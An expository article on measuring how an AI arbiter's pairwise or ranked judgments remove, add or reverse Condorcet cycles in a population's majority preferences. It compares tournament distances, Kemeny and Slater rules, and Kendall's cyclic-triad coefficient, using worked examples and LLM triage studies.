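# Measuring whether an AI arbiter removes or adds cycles in a population's majority preferences

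## Majority cycles and the two errors an arbiter can make

Most of a group can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A, even if nobody in the group has circular preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet published this finding in 1785, and it is one of the oldest in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one collective decision. Such cycles are rare in large elections, but one occurred in the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, where majorities of voters preferred Arab to Gordon, Gordon to Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab.

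The finding matters for AI systems that choose between options on behalf of many people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual way of training language models on human feedback as a case of preference aggregation: the people who compare the model's responses disagree with one another, and training collapses their judgments into a single collective preference. Call an AI system an arbiter when somebody scores its collective judgments between alternatives against the majorities of a population. (Majority preference is a disputed standard, but it is at least a definite one.)

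An arbiter can choose B where most people chose A. It can also remove a cycle, by producing a ranking when the population's majority preferences form a cycle, or add one, by producing a cycle when those preferences form a ranking. Counting wrong pairs doesn't distinguish between these last two errors, even though removing a cycle makes the majority preferences look more consistent than they are and adding one makes them look less consistent.

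### From individual rankings to a majority tournament

Suppose every person in a group ranks the same alternatives from best to worst, with no ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ranking as a relation that covers every pair of alternatives, never places an alternative above itself, and is transitive, so anyone who ranks Y above W and W above Z also ranks Y above Z. The list of everyone's rankings is called the preference profile.

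To get from the profile to the majorities, take the alternatives two at a time and count heads. With an odd number of people no pair can tie, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, point out, so each pair has a winner. Now draw each alternative as a point and, for each pair, an arrow from the winner to the loser. The drawing is the majority tournament. (The word comes from round-robin sport, where every player meets every other player once.)

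An arrow does not show how close the vote was. The margin measures this as the number of people who prefer the majority's choice minus the number who prefer the other alternative. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on a voting method of that name, contrasts the margin with "winning votes", which counts only the people in the majority. When everybody ranks every alternative, each number determines the other. For example, among 21 people, a vote of 15 to 6 has 15 winning votes and a margin of 9. Halpern and colleagues use shares of the population instead of head counts, so the same margin becomes 9/21, or about 0.43.

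A tournament is transitive when a single ranking reproduces all its arrows. Plenty of divided groups have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate wins its three head-to-head contests by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7, and the other three candidates fall into a clear order behind it. Disagreement alone, then, does not produce a circle. It takes a particular kind of disagreement, and three voters are enough to show it:

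| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each contest ends two to one, and the three results form a cycle. Felsenthal (2010) explains that the paradox arises because different people make up the different majorities. No voter in the table belongs to all three majorities, and none could, because that voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

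Three alternatives whose arrows run in a circle form a cyclic triad. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use the older name "circular triad" and describe it as the minimal unit of intransitivity. This is accurate because any longer cycle in a tournament contains a cyclic triad. If a cycle of four or more alternatives begins P, Q, R, there must be an arrow between P and R. If that arrow runs from R to P, the three form a cyclic triad. If it runs from P to R, leaving out Q gives a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cyclic triad. A tournament without cyclic triads therefore has no cycles of any length, so checking triads is enough to find out whether it has any cycles.

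A cycle leaves majority rule without a winner. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in pairwise majority votes, and the three voters above do not have one. If they decide by successive votes, the outcome depends on the order, because the alternative left out of the first vote always wins. If they start with A against B, A wins that vote and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, the final winner is A, and if they start with C against A, it is B.

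The usual fallback is the top cycle, or Smith set, which is the smallest set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle contains only that alternative. For the three voters, it contains A, B and C, so majority rule cannot eliminate any of the alternatives.

### A population of 21 people

A slightly larger example leaves room for an arbiter to make several different mistakes. Twenty-one people rank five alternatives:

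| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | A B D C E |
| 6 | B C A D E |
| 6 | C A B D E |

Five alternatives make ten pairs, with these results:

| Majority result | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| B over C | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| C over A | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| C over D | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A over D, B over D | 21 | 0 | 21 each |
| A, B, C and D over E | 21 | 0 | 21 each |

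The ten margins add up to 150. Most of that total comes from pairs on which nobody disagrees.

Five alternatives also make ten triads. Nine are transitive and one is cyclic, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No alternative beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. The top cycle is A, B and C, followed by D and then E.

The narrowest majority in the cycle is for C over A, by 12 to 9. If two of those twelve people swapped A and C in their rankings and changed nothing else, A would beat C by 11 to 10 and the tournament would be transitive, with the ranking A B C D E. The majority for C over D could be reversed just as easily, but that would have a quite different effect.

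### Removed, added and reversed cycles

The arbiter also picks a winner for each pair, so its output is a tournament on the same five alternatives, and we can compare it with the population's majority preferences one triad at a time.

| Triad in the population | Same triad in the arbiter's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | Transitive | Removed cycle |
| Transitive | Cyclic | Added cycle |
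| Cyclic | Cyclic, in the opposite direction | Reversed cycle |
| Cyclic | Cyclic, in the same direction | The arbiter has it right |
| Transitive | Transitive | No cycle error, though the order may be wrong |

A removed cycle is false transitivity. Readers of the arbiter's output see a consistent ranking and have no reason to suspect that a majority prefers another alternative to the apparent winner. An added cycle is a spurious deadlock, which readers may try to resolve with a tie-breaking rule or a lottery even though the population's majority preferences already put those three alternatives in order. With a reversed cycle, the output correctly shows a deadlock but has the wrong winner in all three pairwise votes.

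An arbiter is more likely to remove a cycle by chance than to add one. Three arrows can point in eight ways, of which two are cyclic and six are transitive. Starting from a cyclic triad, an arbiter removes the cycle if it reverses any one or two arrows, while reversing all three produces the opposite cycle. Starting from a transitive triad with the order X, Y, Z, it adds a cycle only if it reverses just the arrow between X and Z, or reverses the other two and leaves that one alone. An arbiter that settled each pair by tossing a fair coin would therefore remove a given cycle three times in four, but turn a given transitive triad into a cycle only one time in four. Careless judgment thus tends to remove existing cycles. But most triads in a typical population are transitive, so even a lower rate of added cycles can produce many of them.

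An added cycle can't be identified from the arbiter's output alone, because every tournament is the majority preference of some population. McGarvey proved this in 1953, and Brandt and colleagues give the proof, which is a construction. For each arrow in the desired tournament, say from X to Y, it uses two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and the remaining alternatives after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining alternatives first, in the reverse of that order, and then X and Y. The two voters agree that X is better than Y and cancel each other out on every other pair. With five alternatives there are ten arrows, so twenty voters suffice, and each margin is 2. A twenty-first voter makes the number odd and cannot overturn any result, so some group of 21 people can produce any given tournament on five alternatives. An arbiter's cycle, or its lack of one, is therefore an error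 only relative to the population that the arbiter was supposed to represent.

### Four arbiters for the same population

Four hypothetical arbiters for the 21 people above cover the possibilities. Each agrees with the majority on every pair except those in the second column.

| Arbiter | Majority results it reverses | Effect on cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | C over A | Removes A, B, C |
| Arbiter 2 | C over D | Keeps A, B, C; adds A, D, C |
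| Arbiter 3 | C over A; B over D | Removes A, B, C; adds B, C, D |
| Arbiter 4 | A over B; B over C; C over A | Reverses A, B, C |

Arbiter 1 puts A above C, although 12 of the 21 people prefer C to A. That one change turns the tournament into the ranking A B C D E, with A as Condorcet winner. A reader would wrongly conclude that a majority prefers A to every other option.

Arbiter 2 puts D above C. This leaves the real cycle intact but adds a second one, in which A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. The 21 people's majorities rank these three without a cycle, with C first, A second and D third. The change also brings D into the top cycle, because A, B and C no longer all beat it, even though all 21 people rank both A and B above D. D's presence there is a mistake because the population's own top cycle excludes it. The unanimous preferences alone would not prove a mistake, since Brandt and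 colleagues note that the top cycle can contain alternatives to which everybody prefers something else.

Arbiter 3 makes both kinds of error. It puts A above C, which removes the real cycle and makes A beat every other alternative. It also puts D above B, which creates a cycle among B, C and D. The population ranked those three in the order B, C, D, and the preference for B over D that Arbiter 3 reversed was unanimous. A check for whether any cycle exists would find one in both the population's preferences and Arbiter 3's output, but would miss that the cycles involve different alternatives.

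Arbiter 4 prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Like the population, it has one cycle, on the same three alternatives, with the same top cycle and no Condorcet winner. It correctly identifies which alternatives are in contention, but it gives the wrong winner for each of the three pairwise votes in the cycle.

### Asking about pairs and asking for a ranking

Arbiters 2, 3 and 4 all produce output that contains cycles, so it cannot have come from a ranking, regardless of the quality of their judgment.

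There are two ways to obtain an arbiter's tournament. One is to ask the system about every pair separately ("A or B?", "A or C?") and record the answers as arrows. The answers don't constrain one another, so all eight patterns can appear in any triad. The other is to ask the system to rank or score all the alternatives and read the arrows off the result. That tournament is transitive by construction, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. For the same reason, reward models, which give each AI response one score, always yield a ranking.

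Any ranking of A, B and C must overrule at least one of the 21 people's majority preferences. The order A B C overrules the 12 people who prefer C to A, B C A overrules the 15 who prefer A to B, and C A B overrules the 15 who prefer B to C. The other three orders each overrule two majorities. Changing the instructions or improving the model can't avoid this as long as the answer has to be a ranking.

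The format of the question limits which errors can show up. An arbiter that answers with rankings or scores can't add or reverse cycles, and it removes every cycle the population has. The format guarantees these results, so the arbiter deserves no credit or special blame for them. The numbers of removed and added cycles reflect the arbiter's own judgment only when the questions are pairwise.

The same system can look quite different under the two formats. Pokharel and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method that always returns the same ranking, such as alphabetical order. It never produces a cycle when scored on that ranking, but its answers on individual pairs can contain any number of cyclic triads.

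Language models produce cycles when they compare options in pairs. *Close and Sort* (2026), a paper on turning cyclic comparisons into rankings, reports that the majority graphs in its LLM-judge data contained a directed triangle (a cyclic triad) in 1,249 of 3,600 cases, or 34.69%.

Such a cycle can arise even when the system's underlying orderings are coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that no single ordering explains models' pairwise answers, but that a mixture of several coherent orderings can produce the same cycles, just as Condorcet's three voters do. Whether the resulting cycle matches one in the population is a separate question.

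Pairwise questions also have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of alternatives, so five alternatives need 10 questions and a hundred need 4,950. Skipping some pairs makes cycles much harder to find, because a triad is usable only when all three of its pairs have answers. If an evaluator asks about a random half of the pairs, about one triad in eight is complete. Answers can also depend on which alternative the question lists first, so some cycles may reflect that order more than any view about the alternatives. Ranking a long list doesn't avoid this problem. Pokharel and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to presentation order, list length and prompt framing, which makes them fragile when they rank many cases at once, and that pairwise questions keep each judgment simple and short.

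Many practitioners combine the two formats by asking about pairs and then using an aggregation method to turn the answers into a ranking. Any such method has to resolve whatever cycles the answers contain, and it can affect the ranking in other ways too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented AI models with pairs of patient profiles and derived two rankings from the same answers, one by the Kemeny-Young method, which looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the pairwise results, and the other from how often each profile won. It reports that for the model Gemma-3-27B, the Kemeny-Young ranking gave drinking habits priority over age, while the win-rate ranking did the reverse.

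Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert in the other direction, breaking rankings of several responses into pairwise labels. The resulting data look like answers to pairwise questions, but the labels from any one ranking cannot contain a cycle. An evaluator who finds no added cycles in a file of pairwise judgments therefore needs to know whether the judgments were collected as pairs or derived from rankings.

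## Edge-flip distance and margin-weighted disagreement

An arbiter's output and the population's majority preferences are two tournaments on the same alternatives. Scoring the arbiter by an existing measure of distance between tournaments gives some very bad arbiters a perfect score, although it seems a natural way to compare the two.

### A distance that ignores names

In *Maps of Tournaments*, Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa (2026) study what kinds of tournament are possible and where real ones fall among them. They measure the distance between every two tournaments in a collection, then plot each tournament as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible. Their data include 20 regular seasons of NBA basketball and 17 tournaments from Polish bridge leagues. For each pair of NBA teams, an arrow runs from the team that scored more points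 in their games against each other that season to the team that scored fewer. They also use many randomly generated tournaments and simulated elections, in which 96 voters rank eight candidates and the majorities supply the arrows.

Nikolow and colleagues mainly use graph edit distance, the smallest number of arrows you would have to reverse in one tournament to make it identical to another apart from the players' names. Ignoring the names makes sense for their purpose, because no basketball team corresponds to any particular bridge team. But it also discards a lot of information. Seven named players can produce 2,097,152 different tournaments, and they count only 456 once names are ignored. In their collection of 12-player tournaments, no two are more than 20 reversals apart, although each tournament has 66 arrows.

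Graph edit distance is slow to compute because it requires finding the best way to match one set of players to the other, and 12 players allow about 479 million matchings. The 12-player map took several days on a server. So Nikolow and colleagues also tried a faster measure based on Katz centrality, a score that rewards beating strong opponents. Each player gets 1 point plus a tenth of the score of each player it beats. If five players form a ranking, their scores from top to bottom are about 1.46, 1.33, 1.21, 1.1 and 1. To compare two tournaments, the researchers sorted each list of scores from high to low and added up the differences position by position.

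The Katz map took 89 seconds. Across pairs of 12-player tournaments, the two distances had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 and a Spearman correlation of 0.513, the highest among the nine centrality scores the paper tried. Nikolow and colleagues call the Katz distance acceptable, if not ideal. That description seems fair for drawing maps, but a correlation of 0.573 means one distance accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

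Both distances are flawed for scoring an arbiter because they ignore which alternative is which. Suppose a population's majorities form the ranking A B C D E and the arbiter returns E B C D A, with the best and worst options swapped. The arbiter reverses the majority preference in seven of the ten pairs. Its graph edit distance from the population is still zero, because exchanging the names A and E turns one ranking into the other. The Katz distance is also zero, because any ranking of five alternatives produces the same five scores. Even an arbiter that reversed the whole ranking would be at distance zero on both measures.

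The same thing happens with cycles. Arbiter 4, from the example with 21 people, reverses all three majorities in the cycle among A, B and C. Swapping the names B and C in its output gives the population's tournament, so its graph edit distance is zero. By this measure it scores better than Arbiter 1, which gets only one pair wrong.

### Keeping the names

Fidelity requires a distance in which A always means A. Go through the pairs one at a time and let *e*(x, y) be 1 if the arbiter and the majority choose different winners for the pair x and y, and 0 if they choose the same one. Let *m*(x, y) be the majority's margin on that pair. Then, counting each pair once:

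- edge-flip distance = sum of *e*(x, y)
- margin-weighted disagreement = sum of *m*(x, y) × *e*(x, y)

With *n* alternatives, the edge-flip distance runs from 0 to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 10 for five alternatives. Margin-weighted disagreement runs from 0 to the sum of all the margins, which is 150 for the 21 people. Both are easy to compute even for long lists, because neither requires searching for a matching.

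| Arbiter | Effect on cycles | Graph edit distance | Edge-flip distance (of 10) | Margin-weighted disagreement (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | Removes one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arbiter 2 | Adds one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arbiter 3 | Removes one, adds one | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Arbiter 4 | Reverses one | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Arbiter 4 is the worst by edge-flip distance, but Arbiter 3 is the worst by margin-weighted disagreement. Arbiter 4 gets the most pairs wrong, but people are divided on all three, with margins of 9, 9 and 3. Arbiter 3 gets only two wrong, but one of them is B over D, which all 21 people agree on. That pair alone adds 21 to its weighted total, as much as Arbiter 4's three pairs combined. If overruling everybody is worse than overruling a narrow majority, the weighted measure gives the better ordering.

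The weights can also be understood by counting disagreements, where each disagreement is one person differing from the arbiter on one pair. With 21 people and ten pairs, there are 210 possible disagreements. An arbiter that always sided with the majority would still leave 30, one for each minority vote in the ten contests. Siding with the minority on a pair adds exactly that pair's margin. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves this identity for rankings. The argument treats each pair separately, so it also applies to arbiters with cycles. Arbiters 1 and 2 therefore leave 33 disagreements each, Arbiter 3 leaves 54 and Arbiter 4 leaves 51.

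Percentages are less informative than these raw numbers. Arbiter 1's disagreement is 3 out of 150, or 2%, but 126 of the 150 come from pairs on which everyone agrees. Adding a sixth option that all 21 people ranked last would raise the total to 255 and lower Arbiter 1's disagreement to 1.2%, though its judgment would be no better. Without D and E, the same mistake would count as 3 out of 21, or 14%.

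### Why removing and adding a cycle can cost the same

Arbiters 1 and 2 tie on both measures, although one removes the real cycle and the other adds a false one. They tie because each reverses one majority of 12 to 9, and neither measure uses any other information about the reversal.

Changing the weights would not help if they still depended only on the margins. Squaring the margins, or ignoring those below some threshold, would still treat C over A and C over D alike, because both margins are 3. The two mistakes differ in the direction of the neighbouring arrows. C over A forms a cycle with A over B and B over C, while C over D belongs to no cycle, but reversing it creates one. A sum over pairs can't take this into account, because whether a triad is cyclic depends on all three of its pairs together.

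The problem shown by the tie gets worse with more options. Suppose a population's majorities rank a hundred options without any cycle, and an arbiter matches the majority on every pair except one, where it puts the last option above the first. Its edge-flip distance is 1 out of 4,950, but each of the 98 options in between now forms a cycle with the first and the last, and the top cycle grows from one option to all hundred. The weighted measure would penalize this mistake more if the margin between first and last were large, but it may not be.

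An arbiter can also remove cycles and get a low agreement score. Nikolow and colleagues describe a "rock-paper-scissors" tournament with 11 players, in which each player beats five opponents and loses to the other five. Turning this tournament into a ranking takes 15 reversals. If majority preferences over 11 options had this structure, an arbiter that ranked them with the fewest reversals would remove every cycle but agree with the majority on only 40 of the 55 pairs, or 73%.

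Populations of people who rank the options are usually much closer to a ranking than that. Most of the simulated elections in *Maps of Tournaments* are close to the fully ordered tournament, even when each voter's ranking is completely random, because the same voters decide every pair and the results therefore aren't independent. With three voters and three candidates, if a majority prefers a to c, the chance that a majority also prefers a to b is about 63% instead of 50%. An arbiter that removes the few cycles in such a population will get very few pairs wrong, so its score will look excellent whether or not anyone cares about the cycles.

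### Slater's rule and Kemeny's rule

An arbiter that must answer with a ranking will inevitably disagree to some extent with a population whose majority preferences are cyclic. The minimum disagreement depends on which of the two measures is used, and each measure has a voting rule that finds this minimum.

Slater's rule selects a ranking that overrules as few majorities as possible. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) describes the winner as the top candidate in a cycle-free tournament at the smallest edit distance from the real one, with the candidates' names kept. For the 21 people, every ranking overrules at least one majority, and three overrule only one: A B C D E, B C A D E and C A B D E. Each of the three overrules a different majority in the cycle, so Slater's rule leaves A, B and C tied, much as the top cycle does.

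Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking with the smallest margin-weighted disagreement. Overruling C over A costs 3, while overruling A over B or B over C costs 9, so Kemeny's rule selects A B C D E. This is exactly the output of Arbiter 1. (Oddly, it is a ranking that none of the 21 people holds.)

Kemeny's original definition selects the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings, without using margins. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, shows that this always selects the same rankings as the margin-based definition, because the totals differ only by a constant, which in this example is the 30 unavoidable minority votes. The nine people who rank A B D C E disagree with A B C D E on one pair each, and the other twelve disagree with it on two pairs each, which gives the total of 9 + 24 = 33.

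Here Slater's rule and Kemeny's rule are compatible, since Kemeny just breaks a three-way tie. They can also conflict outright. *Close and Sort* gives an example with four items and weights based on the odds that one item beats another. Call the items P, Q, R and S:

| Preferred result | Weight |
|---|---|
| R over P | 25 |
| P over Q | 15 |
| P over S | 8 |
| S over R | 6 |
| Q over R | 5 |
| Q over S | 2 |

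Slater's rule returns P Q S R, which overrules only one preference, R over P, but that is the strongest in the table. Kemeny's rule returns R P Q S, which overrules two preferences with a combined weight of 11. The two rules place R at opposite ends of the ranking. In the paper's random tests on comparison data with a particular mathematical structure, the Slater ranking failed to minimize the total weight of overruled preferences in 14.7% of cases with four items and 63.6% of cases with 32 items.

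Computer scientists know both rules as versions of the minimum feedback arc set problem. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. In a tournament, reversing the arrows of a smallest such set also leaves no cycles, so the reversed tournament is a ranking. Slater's rule reverses the set with the fewest arrows, and Kemeny's reverses the one with the smallest total margin. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, prove that dropping any arrow from a set with the fewest arrows leaves some cyclic triad unbroken. Slater's rule therefore overrules a majority only where a cyclic triad requires it. The majority for C over D belongs to no cyclic triad among the 21 people's majorities, so breaking the cycles would not require an arbiter to overrule it.

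*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses the weighted version to merge several evaluators' rankings into one. Its worked example has an error that shows why it helps to check the majorities first. The three rankings are A B C, B A C and C A B, and the paper gives B A C as the ranking with the least total disagreement. But A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. These majorities form no cycle, and A B C agrees with all of them. Its total disagreement is three, compared with four for B A C.

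### When the minimum is hard to find

Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of alternatives. Deciding who wins under Slater's rule is probably harder. Lampis proves that this problem is complete for parallel access to NP, a class that most experts believe is larger than NP, even for tournaments that come from just seven voters.

Kemeny's rule can be hard to compute even when the population is small. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) showed that it is hard with seven voters. The case of three voters stayed open for 25 years, until Peters and Madarasi independently proved in July 2026 that it is also hard. Peters credits an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, with finding the key construction in his proof. Madarasi also shows that even checking whether a given ranking is optimal is hard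 with three voters, so an evaluator can't count on a quick way to confirm that an arbiter's ranking is optimal.

These results concern long lists. Five alternatives have only 120 possible rankings, which a computer can check almost instantly. *Close and Sort* notes that dynamic programming, an exact method, takes a number of steps proportional to *n* × 2^*n* for *n* alternatives. That is about 21 million for 20 alternatives, which is still quick, but the method is infeasible for a hundred. Running time also depends on a tournament's structure. For the 12-player tournaments in *Maps of Tournaments*, finding the Slater winners generally took longer the further a tournament was from a ranking.

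When the exact minimum is too hard to compute, an evaluator can bound it. Any ranking gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, the evaluator can take cyclic triads that have no pair in common and add up the smallest margin in each, since every ranking must overrule at least one majority in each triad. The 21 people have only one cyclic triad, and its smallest margin is 3, so the lower bound is 3, which is also the exact minimum.

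In some populations the minimum is zero and no search is necessary. Madarasi uses the classical fact that if each majority includes more than two thirds of the people, there are no cycles and the majorities already form the best ranking. This is because one person can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so the three majorities cannot average more than two thirds. The 21-person cycle reaches that limit exactly, since its majorities of 15, 15 and 12 add up to 42, which is twice 21.

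### Unavoidable cost and excess cost

The Kemeny minimum makes it possible to split a ranking arbiter's score into two parts. The unavoidable cost is the margin-weighted disagreement of the best possible ranking. The excess cost is whatever the arbiter adds to that:

excess cost = the arbiter's margin-weighted disagreement − the Kemeny minimum

*Close and Sort* uses the same idea under the name "regret", with its odds-based weights in place of margins. For the 21 people the unavoidable cost is always 3, and the excess depends on the ranking:

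| Arbiter's ranking | Majorities overruled | Total cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | C over A | 3 | 0 |
| A B D C E | C over A; C over D | 6 | 3 |
| B C A D E | A over B | 9 | 6 |
| C A B D E | B over C | 9 | 6 |
| E B C D A | Six majorities | 114 | 111 |

All five rankings remove the cycle and have a graph edit distance of 1 from the population, but the excess cost separates them sensibly. It is small for the second ranking, which nine of the 21 people hold. It is large for the last, which puts the option that everybody ranks last at the top, a choice that the population's cycle does not justify.

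An evaluator could make the same split with edge flips, using Slater's minimum of 1. The rankings that start with A B C, B C A and C A B would then all have zero excess. This is reasonable if the evaluator knows only the directions of the majorities or doesn't trust the margins, perhaps because they come from a small sample.

An arbiter with zero excess disagreement can still misrepresent the population. The ranking A B C D E is the best one available, but it puts A above C when 12 of 21 people prefer C. Readers can only know that the ranking overrules a majority if the unavoidable disagreement is reported next to the excess. The cycle can matter even when the unavoidable disagreement is small. Here it is 3 out of 150, but the overruled majority is the only one that keeps A from beating every other option.

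The split also depends on how the evaluator put the question. If Arbiter 1 had to return a ranking, its disagreement score of 3 was unavoidable, because no ranking could have scored lower. If it answered "A or C?" as a separate question, it could have chosen C and matched the majority on all ten pairs, so the lowest possible score was zero and all 3 points are the arbiter's error.

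## Counting cyclic triads, and why the total misleads

Counting an arbiter's cycles is a poor test of whether it represents a population, because two arbiters can have the same number of cycles in quite different places. M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith published a way of counting cycles in 1940 to measure how reliably a person compares things two at a time. The count suits that purpose well, and researchers now use it on language models.

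### The count and the coefficient of consistency

Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one to get the total. Kolesnik, Mitchell and Przybyłowski (2023), in *Coxeter interchange graphs*, give a short proof that the number of wins each alternative has is enough. In a transitive triad exactly one alternative beats the other two, and in a cyclic triad none does. An alternative with *s* wins is therefore at the top of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 transitive triads, one for every pair of alternatives it beats. With *n* alternatives there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triads altogether, so:

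cyclic triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2

In the 21 people's majority preferences, A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none. The sum is 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9, and subtracting it from the ten triads leaves one cyclic triad.

The count is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. The maximum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of alternatives and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number, so it is 5 for five alternatives and 1,120 for thirty. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the actual count divided by this maximum. A ranking has a coefficient of 1, and the 21 people's majorities have 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

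These formulas apply only when every pair has a winner. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) gives the maximum for four alternatives as 2 without ties and 4 with them, so an evaluator who lets the arbiter answer "tie" needs a different formula.

### Homeless services and emergency triage

Pokharel and colleagues applied the coefficient to decisions where a bad ranking could do real harm. They gave language models pairs of households from St. Louis and asked which was more vulnerable, meaning more likely to need homeless services again within two years. They also gave the models pairs of emergency patients from a Boston hospital and asked which one staff should see first. The models, all small and open, were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further.

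The researchers began with 30 cases from each dataset and asked each model about all 435 pairs. They then asked about a random 40% of the pairs in the full datasets of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and in a sample of 500 patients, so only about 6% of triads are complete. This still leaves nearly 1.9 million complete triads for the young people. Because the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers, the cyclic share of the complete triads is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole tournament.

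They ran each full dataset twice, sampling new pairs each time, and turned each run's answers into a ranking. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Each cell below gives the coefficient of consistency, averaged over the two runs, followed by Kendall's tau.

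| Cases | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | 0.917; 0.923 | 0.851; 0.887 | 0.839; 0.925 |
| 698 families | 0.867; 0.880 | 0.815; 0.885 | 0.793; 0.930 |
| 500 patients | 0.900; 0.895 | 0.839; 0.896 | 0.819; 0.897 |

Llama had the highest coefficient on all four datasets. Qwen came second for the single adults and had the lowest coefficient on the other three, yet its rankings agreed best between runs on all four. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things and that practitioners should use both.

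The reversal is clear for the families, but the evidence for it is weak elsewhere. For the patients, the three agreement scores differ by less than 0.003, and each comes from a single pair of runs. The coefficients are also easy to misread, because at most about a quarter of the triads in a long list can be cyclic. Llama's 0.917 for the young people therefore means that about 2% of triads were cyclic, and Qwen's 0.839 means about 4%.

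A method can have a high coefficient but low agreement. For example, one that shuffled the cases and answered every question from the shuffled order would have a coefficient of 1, but its rankings would be different every time. Agreement also depends on how many questions the evaluator asks. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues found that agreement rose from roughly 0.55 with 20% of the pairs to 1 with all of them, while the coefficient stayed at about 0.86. They therefore advise collecting more comparisons when agreement is low and the coefficient is high, but more comparisons won't help when the coefficient itself is low.

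It makes sense to treat a cycle as a defect in triage, because the rank of a household caught in one depends on how the software breaks the cycle. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. An arbiter that gave the 21 people the ranking E B C D A would have a coefficient of 1 and produce the same ranking in every run, even though everybody ranks E last.

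The coefficient is convenient because an evaluator can calculate it from the arbiter's answers alone, but that also means it can't measure how faithfully the arbiter reflects a population's preferences. If the population's own coefficient is 0.8, an arbiter that scores 1 must have removed cycles that exist in the population's majority preferences.

### What one reversal does to the total

Suppose an arbiter matches the population except for one reversed majority. If the old winner had *s* wins, it now has *s* − 1, and it is at the top of *s* − 1 fewer transitive triads. If the old loser had *t* wins, it now has *t* + 1, and it is at the top of *t* more. Every transitive triad lost is a cyclic triad gained, so:

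change in cyclic triads = old winner's wins − old loser's wins − 1

Arbiter 1 reverses C over A. Both have three wins, so the change is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 and the cycle disappears. Arbiter 2 reverses C over D, so the change is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. Reversing D over E would change nothing, since 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Mistakes between neighbours in a ranking do not change the total, but those between distant alternatives can raise it a great deal. The formula also gives the 98 cycles that come from putting the last of a hundred ranked options above the first, since 99 − 0 − 1 = 98.

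The formula gives only the net change, and one reversal can remove some cycles while adding others. If the old loser beats a third alternative that beats the old winner, the three form a cycle that the reversal removes. If the old winner beats a third alternative that beats the old loser, the three are transitive and the reversal makes them cyclic.

An arbiter can remove one cycle while adding another. Imagine a second population whose majorities match Arbiter 2's output, with one cycle on A, B and C and another on A, D and C. Its arbiter gets a single pair wrong and puts C above B. This makes A, B and C transitive but creates a cycle on B, C and D. B had three wins and C had two, so the error only swaps their win counts, and the total number of cyclic triads and the coefficient stay the same.

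### The four arbiters' totals

| | Wins of A, B, C, D, E | Cyclic triads | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Arbiter 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Arbiter 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Arbiter 3 | 4, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Arbiter 4 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The highest coefficient is the wrong standard, because it favors Arbiter 1, which is more consistent than the people it is supposed to represent. A better standard is how close an arbiter's coefficient is to the population's. It distinguishes Arbiter 1 from Arbiter 2, which neither edge-flip distance nor margin-weighted disagreement could do. But Arbiters 3 and 4 match the population's coefficient exactly, even though they disagree with the population most on both of those measures.

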